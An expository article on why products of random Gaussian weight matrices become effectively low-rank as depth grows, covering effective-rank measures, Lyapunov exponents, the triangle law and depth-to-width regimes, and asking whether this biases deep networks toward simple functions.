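# Why products of random Gaussian weight matrices become effectively low-rank with depth, and whether this biases deep networks towards simple functions

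## What do products of random matrices have to do with deep networks?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, which training tunes until the function fits a set of examples. A deep network computes its output in many successive steps, or layers. Before training, a computer usually sets the weights at random, drawing each one independently, often from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Since each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, or matrix, an untrained deep network is in part a long product of random matrices. As more Gaussian matrices enter such a product, a few directions increasingly dominate it. Some researchers think this partly explains why deep networks with far more weights than training examples still tend to give good answers on new data. On their account, depth biases a network towards simple functions before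 it has seen any data.

Mathematicians studied products of random matrices before machine learning used them. *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices* (Akemann and Ipsen, 2015) traces this work to 1960, when Furstenberg and Kesten studied such products in connection with dynamical systems, where a sequence of matrices acts on a changing state. Exact formulas for a finite number of matrices of finite size came only in the decade before that review.

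### Layers as matrices

A layer takes a list of numbers, the vector x, as input. Its weights form a matrix W with one column for each input and one row for each output. The layer computes each output by multiplying every input by the matching weight in that output's row and adding the results, so the full list of outputs is the vector Wx. Most networks then apply a fixed nonlinear function to each output separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

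A linear network omits the nonlinear step. Its first layer turns x into W1x, the second turns that into W2W1x, and after L layers, where L is the network's depth, the output is WL⋯W2W1x. The product WL⋯W2W1 is a single matrix, called the end-to-end matrix, that has the same effect as all the layers together. For simplicity, each weight matrix here is square, and the width n is its number of rows and columns.

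A single matrix can compute anything a deep linear network can, but deep linear networks are useful to study because they isolate the effect of multiplying matrices, which also occurs in nonlinear networks. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine et al., 2026) points out that a ReLU network behaves linearly as long as the input stays within a region where the same units remain at zero. Inside such a region, the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input (the Jacobian) is exactly a product of the weight matrices, with diagonal matrices of zeros and ones between them. This product can have many factors, since *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) puts the depth of frontier models on the order of a hundred layers. However, those models also contain connections that carry the signal around each layer, which alter the product substantially.

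### Random starting weights

Drawing the weights at random requires choosing their variance, v. Suppose their mean is zero. Each output is a sum of n random terms, so a layer multiplies the squared length of its input by nv on average, and L layers multiply it by (nv) to the power L. With n = 100 and v = 1, ten layers lengthen a typical vector by a factor of around ten billion. If v is much below 1/n, the vector shrinks exponentially with depth. Setting v = 1/n keeps the average factor for squared length at one, whatever the depth. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) derives a variance of 2/n for ReLU networks, where the factor of two makes up for the half of the signal that ReLU discards.

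A matrix with independent normal entries of mean zero and equal variance is called a Ginibre matrix. It is isotropic, meaning that rotating its inputs or outputs leaves its probability distribution unchanged. The product of several independent Ginibre matrices is isotropic too, so stacking random layers does not favour any particular direction in the input or output space. Depth can therefore change the distribution only through the amounts by which the product stretches vectors.

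### Singular values and two kinds of rank

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. A 2×2 matrix turns the circle of points at distance one from the origin into an ellipse. Half the length of the ellipse's long axis is the first singular value, s1, and half the length of its short axis is the second, s2. In n dimensions, a sphere becomes an ellipsoid with n half-axes, s1 to sn, listed from largest to smallest. Any square matrix therefore acts in three steps: it rotates (and perhaps reflects) the space, stretches it along perpendicular axes by s1, s2 and so on, and rotates it again.

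The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A 2×2 matrix with singular values 1 and 0 flattens the unit circle into a line segment, permanently losing one dimension of the input. If the singular values are 1 and 0.001, the circle becomes an ellipse a thousand times longer than it is wide. For most purposes this ellipse is also a line segment, but the matrix still has exact rank 2.

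Exact rank doesn't capture how products of Gaussian matrices change with depth, because without bottlenecks it stays full with probability one. A square matrix loses rank only if its determinant is exactly zero. With Gaussian entries this has probability zero, just as a draw from a normal distribution has probability zero of being exactly 3. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so even a product of a thousand square Gaussian matrices has full rank with probability one. A bottleneck, meaning a layer whose width h is smaller than both the input and output dimensions, limits the product's rank to at most h, whether or not the weights are random. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) assumes there are no bottlenecks, and so does this discussion. "Low-rank" here therefore always means *effectively* low-rank,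 with all n singular values positive but most of them negligible beside the largest.

To make "negligible" precise one could set a cutoff, scale the singular values so that they sum to one, and count those above it. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, tried this and found that the count depended heavily on the cutoff. A smoother measure comes from signal processing, where Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, introduced it in 2007. They also scale the singular values to sum to one, which gives shares p1, p2, …, pn, and treat the shares as if they were probabilities. The Shannon entropy of the shares,

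H = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + … + pn ln pn),

is the spectral entropy. It is zero when one direction has everything and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all directions have equal shares. Its exponential turns the entropy back into a count of directions, and this exponential is what Roy and Vetterli call the effective rank. It lies between 1 and the exact rank, equals the exact rank only if all the nonzero singular values are the same, and does not change when one multiplies the whole matrix by a constant.

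They illustrate this with a 4×4 correlation matrix that depends on a single number ρ. Its exact rank is 4 for every ρ between 0 and 1, and drops to 1 at ρ = 1. Its effective rank falls continuously, and by their formula is about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9. They also interpret the exponential in terms of data compression. Suppose R independent random vectors have variances along the principal directions equal to the matrix's singular values, and their components are multiplied together in every combination. Describing the result fully takes n to the power R coefficients. When R is large, a far smaller number K is enough for an error close to zero, and the R-th root of K approaches the effective rank, which is therefore the average number of dimensions per vector that must be kept.

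A second measure, the participation ratio, is the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes this kind of ratio as a "softer" lower bound on the rank. The ratio is k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and if one of the k shrinks a little, it falls to between k − 1 and k.

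If four singular values are (1, 1, 1, 1), every share is 1/4, the entropy is ln 4, and both counts equal 4. If they are (1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001), their sum is 1.111 and the shares are roughly 0.900, 0.090, 0.009 and 0.001. These shares contribute 0.095, 0.217, 0.042 and 0.006 to the entropy, for a total of 0.360. The participation ratio is 1.0101² divided by 1.0001.

| Measure | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001) |
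|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 4 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.386 | 0.360 |
| Exponential of spectral entropy | 4 | 1.43 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1.02 |

Different papers report different measures, which explains the gap between 1.43 and 1.02. Most of the gap comes from squaring the singular values. Squaring them before taking the entropy lowers its exponential from 1.43 to 1.06, because squaring nearly removes the smaller directions. Without squaring, a second direction a tenth as strong as the first still contributes to the entropy. The rest of the gap comes from a general inequality. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that a participation ratio never exceeds the exponential of the entropy computed from the same shares.

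The names of these measures are also used inconsistently, so a reported value is hard to interpret without its formula. Huh and colleagues use "effective rank" for the entropy itself, without the exponential, so a value of 2 in their plots corresponds to about 7.4 directions. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, print a participation ratio that uses the singular values without squaring them, which would give 1.22 for the second example.

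With v = 1/n, the squared singular values of the end-to-end matrix sum to n on average at every depth, but that average doesn't determine how evenly the total is spread among them. For example, the singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) have squares that sum to 4, and so do (1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001) after each is multiplied by 1.99. Both sets pass on a signal of the same average strength, but with the second, nearly all of that strength lies along one direction. Changing v would not make the spread more even, because it multiplies every singular value by the same factor, which leaves every count of directions unchanged.

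### The same maps, with different probabilities

A deep linear network can compute exactly what a single matrix can. Given any matrix W, set the first layer to W and every other layer to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and the end-to-end matrix is W. In the other direction, a product of matrices is always just a matrix. Without a bottleneck, then, one layer and fifty layers offer the same set of linear maps, and the additional weights buy no new ones. (Nonlinear networks are different. Extra layers enlarge the set of functions they can compute, which makes the effect of depth harder to isolate.)

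Depth changes how probable each map is under a random draw. In the smallest case, n = 1, each layer is a single number, which we take to be a standard normal variable. One layer gives an end-to-end number between −0.1 and 0.1 about 8% of the time, and the product of two layers does so about 22% of the time. A single layer gives a number outside the range from −3 to 3 in 0.3% of draws, and the product of two does so in 2%. Both networks can produce any number, but the deeper one produces very small and very large numbers more often and middling ones less often. A single nonzero number always has rank 1, but when n is larger, the same kind of spreading can act on some directions more than on others.

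In any network, each setting of the weights determines one function, and many settings can determine the same one. In a two-layer linear network, for example, multiplying W1 by any invertible matrix and W2 by its inverse leaves the end-to-end matrix unchanged. *A brief note on simplicity bias* explains that a probability distribution over weights therefore induces a distribution over functions. This distribution is the network's prior, and it induces a distribution over any measure of the functions' complexity. For linear networks of equal width, depth changes the prior but not the set of available functions. Because of isotropy, two end-to-end matrices with the same singular values always have the same probability density, so depth only shifts probability from some lists of singular values to others.

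### Two claims

The first claim is a theorem about random matrices and doesn't involve data or training. If the width stays fixed while the number of independent Gaussian layers grows, the effective rank of the end-to-end matrix falls towards 1, because its singular values grow or shrink at different rates per layer. Alexander and colleagues rely on one form of this result: for any chosen tolerance, a Gaussian product scaled to unit size lies within that tolerance of some rank-one matrix, with a probability that approaches 1 as depth increases. The remaining questions are mostly quantitative, especially how large the depth L must be for a given width n.

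The second claim is that this distribution biases learning towards simple functions. Huh and colleagues conjecture that a greater proportion of weight settings produces internal representations of low effective rank in deeper networks, and that deeper networks are therefore more likely to have such representations after training. Whether the second part follows from the first depends on the training procedure. It follows almost by definition for the procedure that Alexander and colleagues analyse, which draws random weights until a draw fits the examples, because this returns each function that fits with a probability proportional to its prior. Practical training uses gradient descent, which starts from a single random draw and changes the weights step by step to reduce the error. This could preserve, strengthen or undo the initial bias. The claim also depends on what counts as simple. The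 identity map, which returns its input unchanged, could be called simple, but it has n equal singular values and so the highest possible effective rank.

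## Why does multiplying Gaussian matrices pull the singular values apart?

A product of many Gaussian matrices stretches one direction far more than the rest, although every direction is equally likely to be the one stretched most, as with a single Gaussian matrix. This happens because two vectors passing through the same random layers gradually line up, so the parallelogram between them becomes long and thin, and its area shrinks relative to the product of their lengths. Using a few facts about normal variables, we can calculate how fast lengths, areas and volumes change per layer. Subtracting each rate from the next gives the growth rate of each singular value.

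### The length of one vector

Let x be a vector of length one, and let W be an n×n matrix whose entries are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/n. Each entry of Wx is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal too. Its variance is (x1² + … + xn²)/n, which equals 1/n because x has length one. The entries of Wx are independent because each uses a different row of W. The squared length of Wx is therefore 1/n times the sum of the squares of n independent standard normal variables. That sum is a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom, written χ²(n) here. Its distribution doesn't depend on x, so the factor by which W stretches a unit vector has the same distribution for every unit vector.

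This makes it easy to chain layers together. The output of the first layer has a length and a direction. The second layer multiplies the length by a new random factor, whose distribution is the same whatever the direction, and the second matrix is independent of the first. The two factors are therefore independent, and so are all the later ones. The logarithm of the length after L layers is a sum of L independent terms, each distributed like

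½ log(χ²(n)/n).

*Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* (Hanin and Paouris, 2021) proves this as a lemma, for volumes as well as lengths. By the law of large numbers, the log-length divided by L approaches the mean of a single term as L grows. The random variation of the log-length around L times that mean grows only like the square root of L.

The mean change in log length per layer is negative, even though a variance of 1/n keeps the average squared length at one, because the average of a logarithm is below the logarithm of the average. For n = 2 the mean is −0.289, so a typical vector keeps about 75% of its length at each layer and about 6% after ten layers. The average squared length is still one after ten layers, because a few draws produce very long outputs.

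### Areas and volumes

A layer maps two perpendicular unit vectors to independent random vectors g1 and g2, each with n independent normal entries. The area of the parallelogram they span is its base times its height. The base is the length of g1, whose square is distributed like χ²(n)/n, as before. The height is the length of the part of g2 perpendicular to g1. A Gaussian vector has no preferred direction, so removing its component along g1 leaves a Gaussian vector in the remaining n − 1 dimensions. The squared height is therefore distributed like χ²(n−1)/n and is independent of the base.

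The singular values separate because of this missing degree of freedom. The second vector adds to the area only through its component perpendicular to the first, which has n − 1 dimensions available, so on average it adds less to the logarithm of the area than the first does. A third vector has n − 2 dimensions available, and so on. A layer therefore multiplies the volume spanned by k perpendicular vectors by k independent factors, whose squares are distributed like χ²(n)/n, χ²(n−1)/n, and so on down to χ²(n−k+1)/n.

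The images are no longer perpendicular when they reach the next layer. But a matrix multiplies every area within a given plane by the same factor, so we can replace the parallelogram with a rectangle of equal area in the same plane and repeat the argument from perpendicular vectors. The same substitution works for volumes in any number of dimensions. Since the next matrix is independent of the earlier ones and its factor has the same distribution for every plane, the log-volume is also a sum of L independent terms.

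### From volumes to singular values

The largest singular value, s1, is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. The product s1s2 is the largest factor by which it multiplies any area, and the product of the first k singular values is the largest factor by which it multiplies any k-dimensional volume. The calculation above used vectors fixed in advance, so it usually gives somewhat less than the maximum.

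For a single vector x, the shortfall depends on the angle θ between x and the input direction that the end-to-end matrix stretches most. The output is at least s1 |cos θ| long, so its log-length lies between log s1 + log |cos θ| and log s1. Because the end-to-end matrix is isotropic, the most-stretched direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so θ has the same distribution at every depth. Hanin and Paouris extend this bound to k vectors by replacing |cos θ| with the volume that remains when the vectors are projected onto a random k-dimensional subspace.

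While the logarithms of the singular values change in proportion to L, the shortfall stays about the same size, so dividing by L makes it vanish. In the limit, the growth rate of log(s1s2⋯sk) is the sum of the means of the k log-factors. Subtracting the same sum for k − 1 vectors leaves only the last term:

μk = mean of ½ log(χ²(n−k+1)/n).

The number μk is the k-th Lyapunov exponent, the average change per layer in the logarithm of sk.

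### The exponents and their spread

To evaluate this mean, start from the moments of a chi-squared variable. With m degrees of freedom, the average of its t-th power is

2^t Γ(m/2 + t) / Γ(m/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Differentiating with respect to t and then setting t = 0 turns the average of the t-th power into the average of the logarithm. The result is log 2 + ψ(m/2), where ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of log Γ. The exponents are therefore

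μk = ½ [log(2/n) + ψ((n−k+1)/2)].

For large x, ψ(x) is close to ln x − 1/(2x), and near zero it falls towards minus infinity. Starting from ψ(1) = −0.577 and ψ(½) = ψ(1) − 2 ln 2 = −1.964, the rule ψ(x+1) = ψ(x) + 1/x gives the values at all other positive integers and half-integers. No two exponents are equal, because ψ increases for all positive x and its argument falls by ½ each time k rises by one. At a fixed width, the ratio of any singular value to the next smaller one therefore grows exponentially with depth.

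The same moment formula gives the variance. Taking the second derivative of its logarithm at t = 0 gives ψ′(m/2) for the variance of log χ²(m), and the factor of ½ in front of the logarithm becomes ¼. Each layer therefore adds

¼ ψ′((n−k+1)/2), or about 1/(2(n−k+1)),

to the variance of log sk once the product is deep. Forrester (2015), in *Asymptotics of finite system Lyapunov exponents for some random matrix ensembles*, derives this variance from the volumes, on the expectation that correlations between different exponents become negligible at large depth.

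For n = 4 the formulas give:

| k | Degrees of freedom | μk | Typical factor per layer | Standard deviation per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.135 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.328 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.635 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.328 | 0.26 | 1.11 |

All four singular values typically shrink, but at very different rates. Based on the exponents, after 20 layers s2 is about 2% of s1, and s4 is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of s1. The gaps between exponents widen further down the list. By the rule for ψ, the difference between μk and μk+2 is 1/(n−k−1), which is smallest at the top. The gap between the last two exponents is ln 2 at every width. So the smallest singular values become negligible first, and the top two take longest to separate.

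For wide matrices the exponents are approximately

μk ≈ ½ log(1 − (k−1)/n) − 1/(2(n−k+1)).

Hanin and Paouris print this expansion at twice its correct value, and in one place they omit the ¼ before ψ′ in the variance. Both look like slips, because their exact formula for μk matches the one above. *The Triangle Law for Lyapunov Exponents of Large Random Matrices* (Isopi and Newman, 1992) also has the factor of ½, giving ½ log(1 − v) as the limit of the exponent when n grows and k/n approaches v. Using the doubled expansion would make the singular values appear to separate twice as fast as they do.

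In the limit of very wide matrices, the typical factor per layer for direction k is exp(μₖ) = √(1 − k/n). This factor ranges from 1 for the strongest direction to 0 for the weakest, and half of the directions have a factor below 0.71. The density of these factors increases linearly as the factor goes from 0 to 1, which is why the result is called the triangle law.

### Two-by-two matrices in full

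With n = 2 the term log(2/n) is zero, so μ1 = ½ψ(1) ≈ −0.289 and μ2 = ½ψ(½) ≈ −0.982. Since ψ(1) − ψ(½) = 2 ln 2, the gap between μ1 and μ2 is exactly ln 2. On a typical draw, s1/s2 therefore grows with depth L like 2^L.

The angle between two outputs shows how this happens. Suppose two inputs start out perpendicular. The area of the parallelogram spanned by their outputs is the product of the outputs' lengths and the sine of the angle between them. On average, the log-area changes by μ1 + μ2 per layer and each log-length by μ1, so the logarithm of the sine changes by μ2 − μ1 = −ln 2, which corresponds to halving the sine. After ten layers, the two outputs typically lie within about 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) of the same line.

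The separation, log(s1/s2), varies a good deal between individual draws. To leading order, log s1 is the sum of the logs of the parallelograms' bases, and log s2 is the sum of the logs of their heights. Each layer adds a variance of ¼ψ′(1) = π²/24, or about 0.41, to log s1 and ¼ψ′(½) = π²/8, or about 1.23, to log s2. Because the bases and heights are independent, the variance of log(s1/s2) grows by the sum of these, π²/6, per layer, and its standard deviation after L layers is about 1.28√L. The average separation, 0.69L, exceeds this standard deviation from about four layers onward.

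With L = 10, the log-ratio has a centre of 10 ln 2 = 6.9 and a standard deviation of 4.1. The central estimate for s1/s2 is thus 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the range within one standard deviation is about 18 to 59,000. At a ratio of 1,024, the exponential of the spectral entropy is 1.008, so the matrix is close to rank one. At a ratio of 18, it is 1.23, so the second direction is still noticeable by that measure, although the participation ratio is only 1.006.

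These estimates leave out the shortfall, which becomes negligible only when divided by a large L and so still matters at ten layers. In two dimensions, the average of log |cos θ| over all angles is −ln 2, so log s1 is on average about ln 2 higher than the log-length of a fixed vector's output. The product s1s2 is the factor by which the matrix multiplies every area, which the shortfall doesn't affect, so log s2 must be lower than estimated by the same ln 2. The log-ratio is therefore centred at about (L + 2) ln 2, which for ten layers is 8.3, or a ratio of roughly 4,000. The random angle also accounts for part of the variation in the vector's length, and removing that part lowers the standard deviation of the log-ratio to about 3.6. Ratios within one standard deviation of the centre then run from about 110 to about 150,000. The correction increases the estimated separation because even a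 single 2×2 Gaussian matrix has unequal singular values, with a median ratio of 3.7.

### Why the size of the weights does not matter

If the weights have variance v instead of 1/n, the formula for the exponents becomes

μk = ½ [log(2v) + ψ((n−k+1)/2)].

The variance v enters each exponent only through log(2v), which is the same for every k, so the differences between exponents do not depend on v. The ratios between singular values in a finite product do not depend on v either, because changing v multiplies all the singular values by the same factor.

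With n = 2 and v = 2/n, for example, μ1 rises to +0.058 and μ2 to −0.635. The larger singular value now typically grows with depth while the smaller one shrinks, and their ratio still doubles with each layer. Choosing v can therefore keep a signal from exploding or dying out, but it cannot stop the singular values from separating. At n = 2, a v of about 0.89 holds the length of a typical output steady, while a v of 0.5 keeps the average squared length at one. In wide matrices, these two values of v are nearly equal.

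### Where the mathematics comes from

The first results concerned only the fastest growth rate. According to *Products of random mappings*, Bellman studied a special case of products of random matrices with positive entries and showed that the average logarithm of each entry grows at a common rate. Furstenberg and Kesten (1960) then proved a much more general theorem in *Products of random matrices*. Nguyen, in *Asymptotic Lyapunov exponents for large random matrices*, states it for independent factors from a single distribution. The theorem requires only that the logarithm of one factor's largest singular value, with negative logarithms counted as zero, has a finite average. Then (1/L) log s1 converges, with probability one, to a number that is the same for every draw. Furstenberg later showed that every starting vector grows at this top rate under a further condition, roughly that the matrices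 do not all preserve some finite collection of smaller subspaces.

Oseledets extended the result to all the singular values in 1968, proving that (1/L) log sk converges to a fixed number for every k. This is now called the multiplicative ergodic theorem. For a given sequence of layers, the input directions that the product stretches most also converge as L grows, but the output directions keep turning because each new layer rotates them again.

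The theorem guarantees that the exponents exist, but it doesn't give their values or guarantee that they differ. For most distributions the values are hard to find. Forrester explains that isotropy makes the problem easier because any fixed set of starting vectors can be used in place of the best set. Cohen and Newman (1984), in *The Stability of Large Random Matrices and Their Products*, used this to find the top exponent for Gaussian matrices. They wanted to know when a system that evolves by repeated random multiplication stays stable, a question that arose from Robert May's work on ecosystems. Newman (1986), in *The distribution of Lyapunov exponents*, then found all the exponents.

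Later work described the fluctuations at finite depth and extended the formulas to other Gaussian matrices. Akemann, Burda and Kieburg (2014), in *Universal distribution of Lyapunov exponents for products of Ginibre matrices*, used an exact formula for the singular values of products of complex Gaussian matrices to show that at large depth each (1/L) log sk follows a normal distribution. For complex entries the argument of the digamma function is n−k+1 instead of (n−k+1)/2, so the gap at n = 2 is ½ rather than ln 2. The ratio s1/s2 then typically grows by a factor of 1.65 per layer, compared with 2 for real matrices.

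In *Lyapunov exponents for products of rectangular real, complex and quaternionic Ginibre matrices*, Ipsen (2018) gives means and variances of the exponents for real matrices too. To test them, Ipsen simulated 4,000 products of 200 random 3×3 matrices and compared histograms of the exponents with the predicted normal curves. For real entries of variance one, the formulas give mean exponents of 0.36, 0.06 and −0.64, with standard deviations of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08. The curves fit the simulated singular values, although Ipsen derived them from the product's eigenvalues, which grow at the same rate as the singular values only at large depth.

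Ipsen's formulas also cover layers of different widths. A layer with m outputs contributes chi-squared variables with m, m−1 and so on degrees of freedom, and each exponent is the average of these contributions over the layers. For example, if the widths alternate between 2 and 4, the gap between the two exponents is 0.44, so the typical ratio of the two singular values grows by a factor of 1.56 per layer. The order of the widths doesn't affect the distribution of the nonzero singular values.

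### Entries that are not Gaussian

The separation does not depend on the normal distribution, although the exact formula does. Reddy (2016), in *Equality of Lyapunov and stability exponents for products of isotropic random matrices*, considers independent draws from any isotropic distribution of invertible matrices that satisfies the same condition on the average logarithm. All the finite exponents are then distinct, unless each factor is a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) times a random number. In that case every factor stretches all directions equally, and so does the product. As Akemann and Ipsen point out, the product of uniformly random orthogonal matrices is another uniformly random orthogonal matrix. Random rotation therefore separates the singular values only if the layers also stretch some directions more than others.

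Explicit formulas also exist for some non-Gaussian isotropic matrices. *Lyapunov exponents for some isotropic random matrix ensembles* (Forrester and Zhang, 2018) calculates the largest exponent and the sum of all the exponents when the rows follow certain beta-type distributions.

Matrices with independent non-Gaussian entries are usually not isotropic, but their exponents often still differ. Reddy quotes a criterion that requires the possible draws to include every rotated version of some matrix that stretches some directions more than others. Entries drawn uniformly from an interval around zero meet this criterion, because every sufficiently small matrix is then a possible draw. *On Contraction Properties for Products of Markov Driven Random Matrices* (Guivarc'h, 2008) shows that the top exponent is strictly larger than the others even when successive matrices depend on one another, provided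 they mix well and generate a large enough group.

None of this gives the size of the gaps. For general independent entries, Isopi and Newman come closest by proving that the triangle law holds in the limit of large n whenever the entries have a bounded density and a finite fourth moment (the average of the fourth power). The overall spread of the exponents in a wide matrix is therefore the same as in the Gaussian case. Their theorem does not give the gap between the first two exponents at a particular width, which determines when a single direction dominates. Hanin and Paouris conjecture that their more detailed results also hold under similar conditions on the entries, but they prove them only for Gaussian matrices.

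Matrices whose entries take only a few values behave differently, because they can lose exact rank. If every entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, half of all 2×2 matrices are singular. At any fixed width n above one, a long enough product of such matrices contains a factor of rank one with probability one. The product then has rank at most one, so exponents beyond the first don't make sense. Nguyen notes that if n is even, the product eventually becomes the zero matrix. Nguyen instead studies products whose number of layers grows more slowly than exponentially in n, for a class of distributions that includes these random signs. When the entries have variance 1/n, the growth rates of s1 and s2 both stay close to zero with high probability, as they do for wide Gaussian matrices, but the bounds are too coarse to show that the two rates differ. In the Gaussian case they differ by only about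 1/(2n) per layer, so as the width increases, the difference becomes harder to detect and takes more layers to have an effect.

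## How deep must a network be, for its width, before the effect is strong?

In a product of wide Gaussian matrices, most directions become negligible within a few dozen layers, whatever the width. But for a single direction to dominate all the others, the network needs many more layers than it has units per layer. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, therefore determines how close the product comes to rank one. In current large language models, this ratio is around 0.01.

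### The gap between the top two singular values

The top two Lyapunov exponents of wide matrices differ by about 1/(2n), so after L layers the log-gap, log(s1/s2), averages about L/(2n). The sum of the variances of log s1 and log s2 grows by about 1/n per layer, so the standard deviation of the log-gap is about √(L/n). Both estimates depend on depth and width only through the ratio L/n.

| L/n | Average log-gap | Standard deviation | s1/s2 at the average |
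|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 × 10²¹ |

The average log-gap grows in proportion to L/n, and its standard deviation in proportion to √(L/n). The two are equal at L = 4n, and the average is twice the standard deviation at L = 16n. For a network 1,000 units wide, these depths are 4,000 and 16,000 layers. The shortfall added 2 ln 2 to the average log-gap of 2×2 matrices but adds only about ln 2 for wide ones, so it makes little difference to the larger entries.

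The first row of the table can't be taken literally. A normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 would make s1 smaller than s2 31% of the time, but s1 is never smaller than s2. Akemann and Ipsen expect the normal approximation to hold only when the exponents are far apart compared with their fluctuations. At L = n they are too close together, and the singular values can't be treated as growing independently of their neighbours.

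### Three regimes

Akemann, Burda and Kieburg (2018), in *From Integrable to Chaotic Systems*, quantify this condition with the width-to-spacing ratio, which is the typical fluctuation of an exponent divided by its distance from the next one. For complex Gaussian matrices, the ratio at the top of the spectrum is about √(n/L). For real matrices it is larger by a factor of √2, because the exponents have the same spacing but twice the variance. Each singular value stays within its own range when the ratio is small, but as the ratio grows, the ranges overlap and neighbouring values repel each other.

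When depth L and width n both go to infinity, the behaviour depends on the limit of L/n. Liu, Wang and Wang (2020) proved this for complex Gaussian matrices in *Lyapunov Exponent, Universality and Phase Transition for Products of Random Matrices*, and Akemann and colleagues independently reached the same answer with the methods of theoretical physics. The mathematician Percy Deift had included the question in a 2017 list of open problems.

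If L/n goes to infinity, the logarithm of each of the top singular values becomes normally distributed. The means of consecutive logarithms are about L/(2n) apart, while each logarithm has a standard deviation of about ½√(L/n) in the complex case. The gap therefore grows faster than the fluctuations, and s1/s2 grows without limit.

If the ratio of depth to width, L/n, approaches a fixed number γ as both grow, the top singular values follow a new family of distributions, for which Liu and colleagues give explicit integrals. Apart from an overall scale, these distributions depend only on γ, so doubling both the depth and the width of a large network of this kind leaves the distribution of s1/s2 almost unchanged. The log-gap, log(s1/s2), stays random and of order one however large the matrices become.

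If L/n goes to zero, the top of the spectrum looks like that of a single random matrix. After rescaling, the logarithm of s1 follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, which also describes the largest eigenvalue of a large random Hermitian matrix. The log-gaps at the top are then of order (L/n)^(2/3), which is larger than the L/(2n) estimated from the Lyapunov exponents. At L/n = 1/64, for example, (L/n)^(2/3) is 1/16 and L/(2n) is 1/128. Even with the larger figure, s1 and s2 differ by only a few percent.

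Hanin and Paouris describe an analogy that connects these cases, in which each of the n exponents is a particle on a line and n/L is the time. At time zero, when the depth is infinite compared with the width, the particles near any given point are evenly spaced. As time passes, they move at random and repel each other, until their positions look like the eigenvalues of a single random matrix. The correspondence holds only for neighbouring exponents, and physicists derived it for matrices with complex entries.

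Neural networks have real weights, for which the results are less sharp. Hanin and Paouris prove bounds for real Gaussian matrices that hold at every finite depth and width. They find that s1/s2 is at least exp(cL/n) with high probability once L is much larger than n log n. They do not specify the constant c, so the bound shows how the gap grows but not what depth a particular width needs. They also prove that any fixed number of top exponents are close to independent normal variables when L exceeds n by somewhat larger logarithmic factors. They suspect that these factors come from their method and that L much larger than n is enough, as it is for complex matrices. Their theorem covers all n exponents at once only when L is well above n to the power 4.5.

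Results on eigenvalues, the numbers by which a matrix multiplies the vectors whose direction it preserves, point to the same threshold. *Phase Transitions for Infinite Products of Large Non-Hermitian Random Matrices* (Liu and Wang, 2019) finds a transition at L proportional to n for the eigenvalues of products of complex Gaussian matrices and products of truncated unitary matrices, which are blocks cut from random rotations of complex space. For real Gaussian matrices, *The Product of m real N×N Ginibre matrices* (2022) identifies L proportional to n as the critical range, in which a substantial share of the eigenvalues are real.

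Akemann and colleagues also used simulations to check whether the result depends on Gaussian entries. They multiplied 250 matrices of size 30×30, using independent complex Gaussian matrices, matrices whose entries take only nine values, or sums of successive Gaussian matrices, which made neighbouring factors correlated. For 1,192 products of each kind, they compared the density of the exponents near the middle of the list with their formula. They interpret the results as supporting universality, although the statistical error was about 10%. The test did not cover the largest exponents, which determine whether one direction dominates.

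For complex matrices, Akemann and colleagues find that the j-th smallest singular value has a width-to-spacing ratio of about √(j/L). Unlike the ratio for the largest singular values, this doesn't depend on the network's width. With 100 layers, the ten smallest singular values are fairly well separated even if there are thousands of others. The transition from separated to overlapping values occurs where j is comparable to L. It moves towards larger singular values as the network gets deeper, and reaches the largest only when L is comparable to n.

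### What the triangle law implies

The triangle law describes all the singular values, and an equivalent form of it says that the numbers sk^(2/L) are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Hanin and Paouris explain why with two facts about eigenvalues. First, if you take the L-th root of the size of each eigenvalue of a wide product and keep its angle, the resulting points fill a disk of radius one evenly. Second, at large depth, the distances of these points from the disk's centre match the L-th roots of the singular values. The area within distance r of the centre is proportional to r², so the squared distances, which match sk^(2/L), are uniform.

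Most earlier proofs took depth and width to infinity one after the other. Hanin and Paouris let both grow together at any relative rate and bound the error. The triangle law therefore holds in all three regimes, even though the gap at the top of the spectrum differs greatly between them.

According to the law, the k-th singular value relative to the first is roughly

sk/s1 ≈ (1 − k/n)^(L/2).

For the direction halfway down the list, this is 2^(−L/2), which is about 0.03 after ten layers and 10⁻¹⁵ after a hundred. It doesn't depend on width, so a network with a million units per layer would lose the weaker half of its directions as quickly as one with a hundred units.

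When k is small compared with n, the expression is approximately exp(−kL/(2n)), which stays above 1/e as long as k is below 2n/L. So roughly 2n/L singular values are within a factor of e (about 2.7) of the largest. That is about 82 singular values when n = 4,096 and L = 100, and about two whenever L = n.

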